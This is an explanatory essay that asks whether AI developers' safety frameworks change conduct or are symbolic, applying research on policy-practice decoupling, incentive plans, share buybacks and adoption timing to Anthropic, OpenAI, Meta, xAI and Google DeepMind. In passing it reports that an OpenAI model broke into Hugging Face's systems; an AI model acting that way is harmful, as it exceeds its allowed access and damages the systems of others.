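# Symbolic or substantive: testing the sincerity of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks

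## AI safety frameworks and the question of sincere adoption

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that had proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. The companies write these policies themselves, mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to them, and revise them often.

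Meta's April 2026 revision shows the difficulty this creates for outsiders. In its original Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would stop developing any model that reached a "critical" level of risk and that it could not make safe. On 8 April it replaced that document with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework has a section on loss of control, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways people cannot rein in. Meta also committed to publishing reports on its test results and its reasons for releasing each model, beginning with Muse Spark.

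Meta's announcement does not show whether the old framework ever changed a decision at the company or whether the new one will. It mentions no release that the old framework delayed or altered. A company that had followed its framework and outgrown it would announce a stricter version in much the same words as a company that had ignored its framework. The report on Muse Spark is better evidence, since Meta had to run tests to write it, but Muse Spark passed, so the report does not show what Meta would have done if Muse Spark had failed.

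### What a safety framework contains

The frameworks differ in length and firmness, but METR found nine recurring elements in them, which fall under four heads.

A framework starts with risk domains, the kinds of catastrophe the developer worries about. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some developers add loss of control or large-scale manipulation, while Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight on risks specific to particular uses.

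Within each domain, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require new precautions. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

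The safeguards include security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model, so anyone who steals them has the model) and measures against misuse after release, such as filters and limits on who gets access. Governance covers who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who oversees that person, what the company publishes, and how it amends the policy.

In METR's counts for December 2025, all twelve companies had provisions on safeguards at release, accountability and updating the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a release. Eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven expressed an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, without which it is easy to miss that a model has crossed a threshold. The provisions that would burden a developer most are therefore among the rarer ones. The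 counts record only whether an element is present, so Amazon's undertaking to "apply appropriate safeguards" past a threshold counts the same as a far more detailed scheme.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the frameworks with international standards for risk management. Each company names someone to manage the risk. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee provides oversight. But the developers often don't explain how they define risk, why they put a threshold where they did, or how they turn a test result into a judgement of how severe or likely the harm is. Most are also vague about whether the people responsible will have the resources to do the job, which the standards require.

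### How an if-then commitment works

These policies differ from a general statement of good intentions because they make if-then commitments, which are promises to apply given safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The developer sets the threshold in advance, tests its models as they grow more capable, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if so applies the corresponding safeguards. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release or, in stricter versions, pauses development.

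OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not it plans a release. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

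In this case the "if" condition was met and OpenAI tightened its measures, but it is harder to say how much of that was due to the framework. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its tighter measures were "not solely" a response to that breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but a company might well have locked Astra down that summer without any framework.

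The mechanism's weak point is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that decision usually rests on the developer's own judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

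### Adoptions and revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks before there was any collective request to do so. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

METR (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore published nothing that METR counted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the Seoul text among the lightest-touch of nine schemes for governing advanced AI, probably because governments negotiated it with the companies in the weeks before the summit. CSIS also warns that a preference for light rules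 does not necessarily mean companies want to do little about safety; they may simply want rules that fit their own products and structure.

| Date | Developer | Adoption or revision |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Sept 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |
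| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Version 2.0 |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 |
| Feb 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft |
| By March 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Version 1.1 |
| 20 Aug 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, full version |
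| 22 Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 |
| 30 Dec 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 (latest) |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal duties |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Updated framework (latest) |
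| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 (3.4 latest) |
| 18 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework under way |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep public lists of their framework versions, and OpenAI and xAI date their documents. The date of Meta's version 1.1 comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning group that compares developers' safety practices. The last entry is based on Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

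Some of these dates are evidence about sincerity. xAI's (2025) draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models "not currently in development", and the company planned to update it within three months. The full version came in August, about three months late. The delay is minor and may only mean that the company was busy, but the deadline was one of the few promises in any framework that an outsider can check. By December, xAI (2025) was presenting its framework as compliant with a new California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

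Google DeepMind's latest revision of its framework, version 3.1, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains alongside the existing Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the addition but found the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement. Six months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included separate assessments against the new levels for weapons risks and for loss of control. The revision had therefore affected safety reporting, but this does not show whether it also affected release decisions.

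### Symbolic, substantive, sincere and insincere

A company's adoption of a policy is substantive if the policy changes its conduct, and symbolic if the company formally adopts the policy but acts as it would have anyway. A policy is insincere if those who adopted it did not intend to follow it. A sincere policy can leave conduct unchanged and an insincere one can change it, as the following examples of invented but ordinary companies show.

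A haulage firm caps its drivers' hours because its managers fear a fatal crash, and its dispatchers start turning down loads that would break the cap. The policy is sincere, and the firm follows it.

An organization can adopt a policy sincerely and still adopt it only symbolically. For example, a retailer's board might resolve to pay small suppliers within thirty days, and mean it. But if nobody changed the accounting system, which pays in monthly batches after two rounds of approval, suppliers would still wait seven weeks. The retailer would not be following its policy, even though nobody had lied.

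Suppose a manufacturer sets up a confidential hotline for staff complaints because a large customer requires its suppliers to have one. The directors do not intend to act on complaints, and no one listens to the messages. When people call a policy window dressing, they usually mean one like this, which is insincere and which the firm ignores from the start.

The last combination is quite possible, though it sounds odd. Suppose a clothing brand signs up to a factory inspection code during a scandal, expecting to let the inspections lapse once newspapers lose interest. But the person it hires to run them takes the job seriously, and the unions learn to quote the code to the directors. Three years later the inspectors are still visiting, so the brand is following a policy that its directors adopted insincerely.

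A breach is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported several shortfalls. For example, it completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it ran tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval to six months. The retailer with the slow invoices could have written that report, and so could a company that found its rules inconvenient, although a company that cared only for appearances would have had little reason to publish the lapses.

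Compliance is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a firm can fully comply with a policy that forbids only what it never wanted to do, and adoption is then symbolic. To call a framework substantive, an outsider needs some idea of what the developer would have done without it.

It is also hard to say what a company "intended", because safety staff may draft a framework in earnest and executives may sign it for the publicity, or the reverse. Intentions change, too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed its pledge to pause, but that alone does not show whether it meant the pledge in 2023.

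### Three sources of evidence

Three research traditions have worked on this problem in other industries. Organisational sociologists use interviews, staffing and budgets to compare an organisation's formal policies with its daily work. They also study the order in which organisations adopt a policy and the pressures on them at the time. Economists of communication look at what a speaker gives up by making a statement, what the speaker stands to gain if others believe it, and whether anyone can check it. Researchers on greenwashing, the practice of presenting a company as kinder to the environment than it is, compare the company's published claims with an outcome measure, such as the tonnes of a pollutant it releases.

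A sociologist assessing Meta's new framework would ask who inside the company can hold up a release and whether they ever have. An economist would ask what Meta gave up by publishing the framework. A greenwashing researcher would look for a measurable outcome, comparable to tons of pollution, but would have trouble finding one because these frameworks mostly address catastrophes that have not happened.

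## How formal policies come apart from practice

Sociologists first studied this problem in schools, which adopted standards and procedures that satisfied governments and parents while teachers went on teaching much as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977) turned this observation into a general theory in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Researchers still use their word, decoupling, for the gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work.

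The process begins with outside pressure, when governments, professional bodies and the public come to regard certain structures, such as a personnel department or a formal planning procedure, as the mark of a well-run organisation. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths, because people hold them without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that adopts such a structure gains legitimacy, which makes it easier to find money and staff, so it benefits even if the structure does nothing for the work.

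An organisation's formal structure often gets in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different authorities conflict. The organisation could refuse the structure and lose its legitimacy, or follow the rules rigidly and let the work suffer. It could also admit that the structure does not fit, or promise reform, but either way it would be acknowledging a fault in its current structure.

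It is easier to adopt the structure formally and let people carry on as they think best. Managers leave the details to professionals, keep the official goals vague and count whatever is easy to count. A school, for example, records how many pupils it enrols and graduates but pays much less attention to what they have learned.

The gap between policy and practice lasts because people avoid looking closely. Close inspection would expose it and force the organisation to change its work or drop the policy. In schools, for example, head teachers rarely sit in on lessons, and the authorities above them accept the school's paperwork. Meyer and Rowan called this "the logic of confidence and good faith".

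Practice can differ from formal policy without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who kept up appearances also felt obliged to make things work behind the scenes, so an organisation can depart from its policy and still do its job well. Safety staff at an AI developer may likewise do more than its framework requires.

Safety frameworks fit the theory fairly well. After the Seoul summit, respectable developers were expected to have one. A framework conflicts with daily work whenever a test or a missing safeguard delays a release. Amazon's promise on safeguards is as vague as many schools' mission statements, and Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 was partly subjective.

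The public can find out fairly easily whether outsiders can inspect a developer. Companies and governments usually announce when an outside body gets access to a model, and anyone can read in a framework who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. But outsiders can't observe whether managers ask to see the test results or take the safety team's word for them. In the schools, much of the decoupling happened at that internal level, between the head teacher and the classroom, where someone who had read only the rules would have missed it.

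### Incentive plans that paid nobody

The theory explained why organisations decouple but gave little help in predicting which ones would. To make such predictions, researchers needed a policy whose use they could measure in many companies at once. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied long-term incentive plans, which award shares or cash if the company meets its targets over several years. Many companies adopted these plans because American investors wanted chief executives' pay tied to results. Chief executives had reason to dislike the plans because they made their pay less certain. But a plan doesn't affect anyone's pay until the board makes a grant under it.

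Westphal and Zajac followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all. Companies granted no shares under 54 per cent of the plans (Westphal and Zajac 2001, *Decoupling Policy from Practice*). Companies that had powerful chief executives or had been performing badly were more likely to neglect their plans.

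For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to bad performance is a public safety failure. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework soon after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, when it had an obvious need to look careful. Outsiders can't tell from this timing whether the rewrite is sincere, because a safety failure also gives a company good reason to write better rules.

Investors apparently could not tell the used plans from the unused ones. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 large and medium-sized US companies and identified 197 plans that the companies adopted between 1985 and 1991. The companies made grants under 95 of these and none under the other 102. For each plan, the researchers calculated the excess return, the change in the share price beyond what movements in the wider market would predict. They also noted whether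 the company had presented the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with shareholders'. The table gives the average excess return over the two days ending on the day the company mailed the news to shareholders.

| How the company presented the plan | Plans it used | Plans it never used |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| As aligning executives with shareholders | 2.15% | 2.83% |
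| Without that explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Share prices rose by about 2 per cent whether or not the company went on to use its plan. The explanation affected the gain more than use of the plan did, roughly doubling the gain from an unused plan. About a year later, the average gain on unused plans was still close to 2 per cent.

Investors may not have been gullible, since it was sensible to price all the plans alike if they could not tell which companies would use them. But every company that made grants under its plan announced the first ones in the same document as the plan, so an announcement without grants meant that none would follow. Westphal and Zajac assumed that investors at the time did not know this.

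Unused plans also protected chief executives from other reforms. Investors were pressing companies to separate the posts of chief executive and board chair and to appoint more outside directors. Companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years but not used it were less likely to do either. Their odds of separating the posts were less than half those of companies that had adopted no plan, other things being equal.

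Praise for a new safety framework is poor evidence that the company will follow it, since investors rewarded companies for adopting pay plans just as generously when the plans went unused. A framework might also prevent stronger measures, as the unused pay plans did. California passed a law on safety frameworks even though companies had already adopted them voluntarily, but nobody knows what legislators would have demanded if the companies had offered nothing.

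### Share buybacks and the chief executive's power

A buyback programme is a board's formal plan to buy the company's own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. The plan sets a number of shares but no date, so a company can announce a buyback, get good press and buy nothing. At the time of the 2001 study, US companies did not yet have to report their purchases every quarter.

Westphal and Zajac collected data on announced and actual share buybacks at 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Buybacks had become fashionable, and the companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the five years before. On average, companies had left 57 per cent of the shares in their earlier plans unbought. In a typical year, a company with a plan in force bought about 9 per cent of the shares it could have bought.

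They expected chief executives to resist buybacks, because executives prefer to control the cash themselves, and expected weak boards to let them resist. They measured a chief executive's power over the board by combining four facts: how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the executive took over, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much of the company's stock the directors owned.

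Companies with more powerful chief executives did buy less, but the difference was small. After adjustment for cash flow, debt, size and other factors, companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation (a typical distance) above average in power bought about 0.4 percentage points less each year, compared with the average of 9. Westphal and Zajac wrote that political factors inside companies "predict strongly" how far companies depart from their plans, which overstates an effect of this size.

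Companies also appeared to learn from one another. A company tended to buy back less stock if one of its directors sat on the board of another company that had neglected its buyback. A company whose contacts had bought nothing under their plans bought about 2 percentage points less each year than one whose contacts had bought everything. The pattern was similar for companies that shared no director but had links to the same bank. The effect of direct links was more than 50% larger at companies with powerful chief executives.

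Companies that had left incentive plans unused later neglected their buybacks too, as did companies whose directors had seen unused incentive plans elsewhere. A company's own record on earlier buybacks predicted this less well. Companies in which pension funds and other institutions held more of the stock completed no more of their buybacks, and possibly less.

A company may fail to finish a buyback for good reasons, such as a price war or a lawsuit that uses up the cash. Westphal and Zajac replied that such setbacks should be equally common at companies with strong and weak chief executives, and so could not produce the pattern. This is a reasonable argument about an average over hundreds of companies, but it does not help anyone judge a single company.

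### Founders and boards at AI developers

The makeup of a board is largely public, so outsiders can apply the same measure to AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg would score near the top of the scale because he has run Meta since he founded it, every other director joined after him, he chairs the board, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes.

Judging a board's independence by titles and appointment dates can mislead. By that measure, OpenAI's board was independent in November 2023, because the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not its chair and most of its members had joined before he took the job. The board dismissed him, but within five days he was back and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. Altman's power came largely from employees and investors who wanted him to stay, which titles and appointment dates don't show.

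This predictor has a deeper problem when applied to safety frameworks. In the buyback study, the chief executive wants to escape the policy and independent directors want to enforce it, because the directors represent the shareholders who would receive the cash. A safety framework protects the public, who do not elect directors. Independent directors who represent investors may want a profitable model released sooner than the founder does. Westphal and Zajac noted that the pressure to decouple policy from practice is much weaker when powerful insiders do not object to the policy. A strong founder who believed in the framework could therefore protect it against the board. To tell whether a founder's power helps or weakens the framework, an outsider must first know what the founder wants, which is much of what the measure was meant to show.

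Anthropic tried to deal with part of this problem in 2023 by setting up a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no shares and can choose some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Outsiders can see who appoints whom, but they can't see whether the arrangement makes any difference until the directors and the founders disagree about a release.

Ties between AI developers are also visible. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and safety researchers often move between developers. But in the buyback study, a tie mattered only when the other company had already neglected its own policy, which the researchers could check by looking up how many shares it had bought. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how developers have used their frameworks.

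A developer's record on its other promises is easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 it had disbanded the team. Companies that neglected one policy tended to neglect related ones, so this counts against OpenAI's other safety policies. It counts only a little, because in the buyback study the gap between companies that had fully used their incentive plans and those that had not used them at all was about one percentage point of purchases a year.

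### Policies that organisations follow and that still fail

A developer could do everything its framework requires and still not make its models safer. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation does what it promised but the activity does not achieve its purpose. They argued that researchers had concentrated on policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation does not do what it promised, and had overlooked this more common and more serious problem.

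Bromley and Powell argue that growing demand for accountability and transparency pushes organisations to bring their practice into line with their policies on everything from the environment to staff morale. Where nobody can tell whether an activity works, organisations monitor the activity itself rather than its results. Bromley and Powell expected this to make internal structures increasingly complex, keep organisations in permanent reform, and draw resources away from their main goals.

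Some AI developers revise their safety policies continually. Anthropic, for instance, issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026. However, a company whose products change every few months would have to amend its rules often anyway.

More monitoring may replace one kind of decoupling, in which organisations don't carry out their policies, with another, in which they carry them out but don't achieve the intended result. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reviewed research published since 2000 and argued that this shift happens when organisations under closer scrutiny start to carry out policies they had first adopted for show. They concluded that modern organisations are less likely to leave a policy unimplemented. That conclusion depends on scrutiny, but AI developers still mostly judge their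 own compliance, so some may not be following their frameworks.

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), the management scholar Frank Wijen argued that even strict compliance with social and environmental standards can be harmful. He called a field opaque when outsiders can't easily see what people do, practices vary widely, and many causes combine to produce the result. Securing compliance in such a field requires uniform rules, strong incentives and shared models of good practice, but uniform rules also prevent people from adapting to conditions that the standard-setters did not foresee. For example, if a standard for coffee growers bans one pesticide, a grower in a damp valley might comply by spraying twice as much of another. Wijen suggested encouraging people to adopt the goal as their own, considering the whole system, and writing narrower standards for particular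 settings. These remedies leave more to the judgement of the people following the standard, which makes compliance harder to check.

AI safety is opaque in all of these ways. Developers run most of their tests in private, their methods differ, and nobody knows exactly how a test result relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

The lapses that Anthropic reported in 2024 show that complying with a rule may have little to do with reducing risk. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, which broke a rule but probably endangered nobody. Tests that leave out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can miss a dangerous ability, even if the company finishes them on time.

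Outsiders can see how much discretion a framework leaves to the developer, but not whether following it reduces the risk, and often the developer can't see that either. This makes revisions hard to interpret. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests, it may have been escaping an inconvenient rule, or it may have learned that frequent tests were a poor use of its staff.

### Unwilling or unable

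Organisations also fail to follow policies that they want to follow. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Donal Crilly, Maurizio Zollo and Morten Hansen, 2012) used interviews with insiders and outsiders to compare seventeen multinational companies. The companies faced similar demands for social responsibility, but their practices diverged from their policies for different reasons.

Some managers only pretended to follow the policy. When they thought it was against their interests, they deliberately exploited the fact that they knew much more about the company than outsiders did. In other cases, a gap opened between policy and practice without anyone deciding that it should. Outside groups wanted different things from the company, its managers disagreed about how to interpret those demands, and different parts of the company responded in their own ways.

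Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer was unwilling or unable to keep a commitment. A developer may release a model without a promised safeguard because its executives did not want to pay for it, because it had too few security engineers, or because nobody yet knew how to build the safeguard. Outsiders see the same missing safeguard in each case, and the company can say each time that the work proved harder than expected. Information about staffing and budgets would help to distinguish these cases, but most of the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared are vague about resources.

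The conditions that Crilly and his colleagues identified don't show whether AI developers are faking compliance or muddling through, because the developers meet both conditions. They know far more about their models than outsiders do, which makes compliance easy to fake. They also face conflicting demands from investors, governments, customers and safety advocates, which makes muddle likely.

The pattern of a company's lapses can help show whether it lacks capacity or is evading its policy. A company that lacks capacity should fail in many places, including some where keeping its promise would have been easy and breaking it brought no benefit. A company that is evading its policy should fail mostly where keeping its promise would mean a large sacrifice, such as delaying the release of a valuable model. Anthropic's three-day delay looks like disorganization, since the company had nothing obvious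 to gain from it. But Anthropic chose which lapses to publish, and a company that wanted to look honest might report trivial lapses and omit serious ones.

The two explanations also become easier to tell apart over time. A company that knows it can't keep a promise can hire people, spend more, or openly reduce the promise to something it can manage. If the same gap remains several years later, and the developer has meanwhile spent billions of dollars on computing power, lack of capacity is a much less likely explanation.

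## Early and late adoption as a clue to motive

Outsiders can't usually see a company's staffing or budgets, but they can often find out when it adopted a policy. Sociologists have used that date as evidence of motive. If an organisation adopts a practice before anyone expects it to, it probably has some use for the practice, while one that waits until all its peers have adopted it may only want to fit in.

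Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker gave the idea its standard form in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983). They studied American cities between 1880 and 1935, when reformers wanted city governments to hire staff by examination and protect them from being fired for political reasons. Until then, the winning party had often given city jobs to its supporters.

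In states that made these civil service procedures compulsory, cities adopted them quickly. Elsewhere the reform spread over decades. Until about 1915, a city's own characteristics, such as the size of its immigrant population, helped predict whether it would adopt, but after that they did not. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities were trying to solve problems in their own administrations, whereas the later ones adopted because people had come to expect civil service rules of any proper city government. Researchers call this the two-stage model.

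### How the inference works

The statistical tool is a hazard model, which estimates how likely an organisation that has not yet adopted a practice is to adopt it at a given moment. With a single characteristic, it looks like this:

hᵢ(t) = exp(aₚ + bₚxᵢ)

Here hᵢ(t) is the rate at which city i adopts the reform at time t, if it has not already done so, and xᵢ is the characteristic, such as the percentage of immigrants. The term aₚ sets the general pace of adoption in period p, and the coefficient bₚ measures how much the characteristic matters in that period. Each additional unit of x multiplies the rate by exp(bₚ), so a coefficient of 0.7 means that one more unit roughly doubles the rate, and a coefficient of zero means that it has no effect.

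Researchers estimate the coefficient separately for each period. If it starts large and falls to zero while cities keep adopting, local circumstances no longer affect which cities adopt. Tolbert and Zucker took this to show that a shared expectation had replaced local need, but they inferred this by elimination, since their model has no measure of what people expected of cities.

Other explanations fit the same pattern. The cities with the most pressing problems adopt first and drop out of the comparison. The remaining cities are more alike, so their characteristics can't predict much about which of them will adopt. Reform may also have become easier once a city could copy its neighbour's examinations, or more attractive once it could see the neighbour's results. A late city could then have adopted the reform for entirely practical reasons. Even if Tolbert and Zucker were right about the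 late adopters as a group, some late adopters may still have wanted to solve patronage problems.

### Quality management in hospitals

A stronger test looks at what organisations adopt as well as when. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. The hospitals were introducing total quality management, a method from manufacturing in which staff teams trace the causes of errors and keep adjusting how they work. Each hospital could choose the parts of the method that suited it or copy the standard programme.

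Early adopters tailored the method to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take the standard form and gained legitimacy from doing so. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary of the study, the researchers also expected early adopters whose partner hospitals used the method to learn from them and customise more, and late adopters with such partners to feel more pressure to copy. The results supported this account.

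This improves on the civil service study because an outsider can examine the policy itself, to see whether it fits the organisation's own problems, which suggests practical use, or copies the standard model, which suggests a wish for approval. Researchers could check that reading in hospitals because they also had data on efficiency.

Later surveys partly support the model. Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann (2021), in *The Sequence of Isomorphism*, compared surveys of hospitals and higher education institutions and found that early adopters of quality management were more likely to have practical reasons, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to what others expected of them.

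But late adopters may still make substantive changes. Levin (2006), in *Effect of Monitoring and Learning on the Decoupling of TQM Practices*, found that hospitals put more quality teams and training into practice if they adopted quality management after the national body that accredits American hospitals began inspecting that part of it. If late adopters mostly want approval, they will do what the people giving approval check.

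In *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009), Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss returned to quality management in American hospitals and challenged the idea that early adopters want to perform better while later ones want to look good. They found that the two motives went together. Early adopters hoped to gain in both performance and reputation, and later adopters worried about falling behind in both. If a hospital has both motives at once, its date of adoption can't separate them. The date may instead show whether managers saw the practice as an opportunity or as protection against a threat.

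The order can also reverse. *Distinctive context divergent pattern*, a study of imported management practices in Turkey, found that elite organisations adopted early and made a show of it, a pattern termed "brandishing adoption". It attributes this to the prestige the practices already had when they arrived, which meant an organisation could gain standing by being first.

One alternative is to ask leaders about their motives. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The interviewers asked what had prompted the plan, who took part and how it helped. Some leaders wanted a management tool, while others were following their peers or taking an opportunity that came up. Charity directors have little reason to hide their motives from academics, but an AI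 company's executives would have much more at stake in their answers.

### The order in which AI developers adopted frameworks

Under the two-stage model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, did so because they had a use for them, while the nine companies that had followed by March 2025 did so because it was expected of them.

The line between early and late adopters is blurred even among these few companies. Google DeepMind published only days before the summit, so it may have been responding to the same pressure as the companies that published later. Those companies had to meet the Paris deadline, which put them in much the same position as cities in states that had made the reform compulsory, although no law bound them. Willing and reluctant companies publish at about the same time when they face a deadline.

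The numbers are also too small for a hazard model. Suppose a researcher tested whether companies with large safety teams adopted sooner, and two of the three early adopters had such a team. The standard error of the coefficient would be roughly the square root of 1/2 + 1/1, or 1.2, so the true hazard ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between an eleventh of the estimate and eleven times the estimate. If all three had large safety teams, the model could not produce a finite estimate at all. Tolbert and Zucker could also watch a coefficient fade over 55 years, while the twelve AI companies all published within about eighteen months.

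Looking for customisation doesn't help much either. Cohere and NVIDIA were among the later adopters, but they departed from the usual pattern by concentrating on risks specific to particular uses. Based on the hospital study, one would expect later adopters to imitate earlier ones. This focus may suit Cohere and NVIDIA because both sell mainly to other businesses, but it may also let them avoid harder commitments about catastrophic risk. In the hospitals, efficiency data helped settle whether customisation was useful, but nobody has comparable data for safety frameworks.

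xAI fits the model best. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and it published its draft in the month of the deadline. Because the draft exempted models already in development, it restricted nothing the company was then building. The full version, which came in August 2025, was already overdue in July, when xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model. Outsiders could not tell whether the draft covered it.

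The content of xAI's draft framework is better evidence of motive than its date. xAI started only in 2023, so it could hardly have adopted a framework when Anthropic did. Anyone fitting a hazard model would have to decide when a company becomes at risk of adopting, and counting from each company's founding would change the order. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took more than two years to publish its first policy. xAI took less than two years to publish its draft and a little over two to publish the full version in August. OpenAI, founded in 2015, took eight years. xAI's full version also set numerical limits on test results, including one for deception, which many earlier frameworks did not.

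### The White House commitments

The best data on early and late adopters in AI concern a different set of promises, the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies made the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, security, information sharing and public reporting, among other things. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

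The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, the commitment on securing model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, which made 480 decisions. They had to support every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the decisions, and the whole team discussed the rest.

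The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Companies that signed earlier scored higher on average.

| Date of signing | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 36.7% to 83.3% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | |

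The September group's individual scores, as printed in the paper, average 42.9 per cent instead of 44.6, apparently because of a misprint in Adobe's score, but the gap is large with either average.

Wang and colleagues thought it possible that the earlier signatories had more time to publish evidence, but both 2023 groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off of 31 December 2024, and the July group had only about two months more than the other. They suggested instead that the July companies' business practices were already closer to the commitments. Apple was an exception, with only about five months before the cut-off.

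The type of company may explain the gap better than the date of signing. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. These six had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 per cent, and were among the richest companies in the field, with the most staff to write about their models. The seventh, Inflection, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. It scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average, despite signing early.

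### What the scores measure

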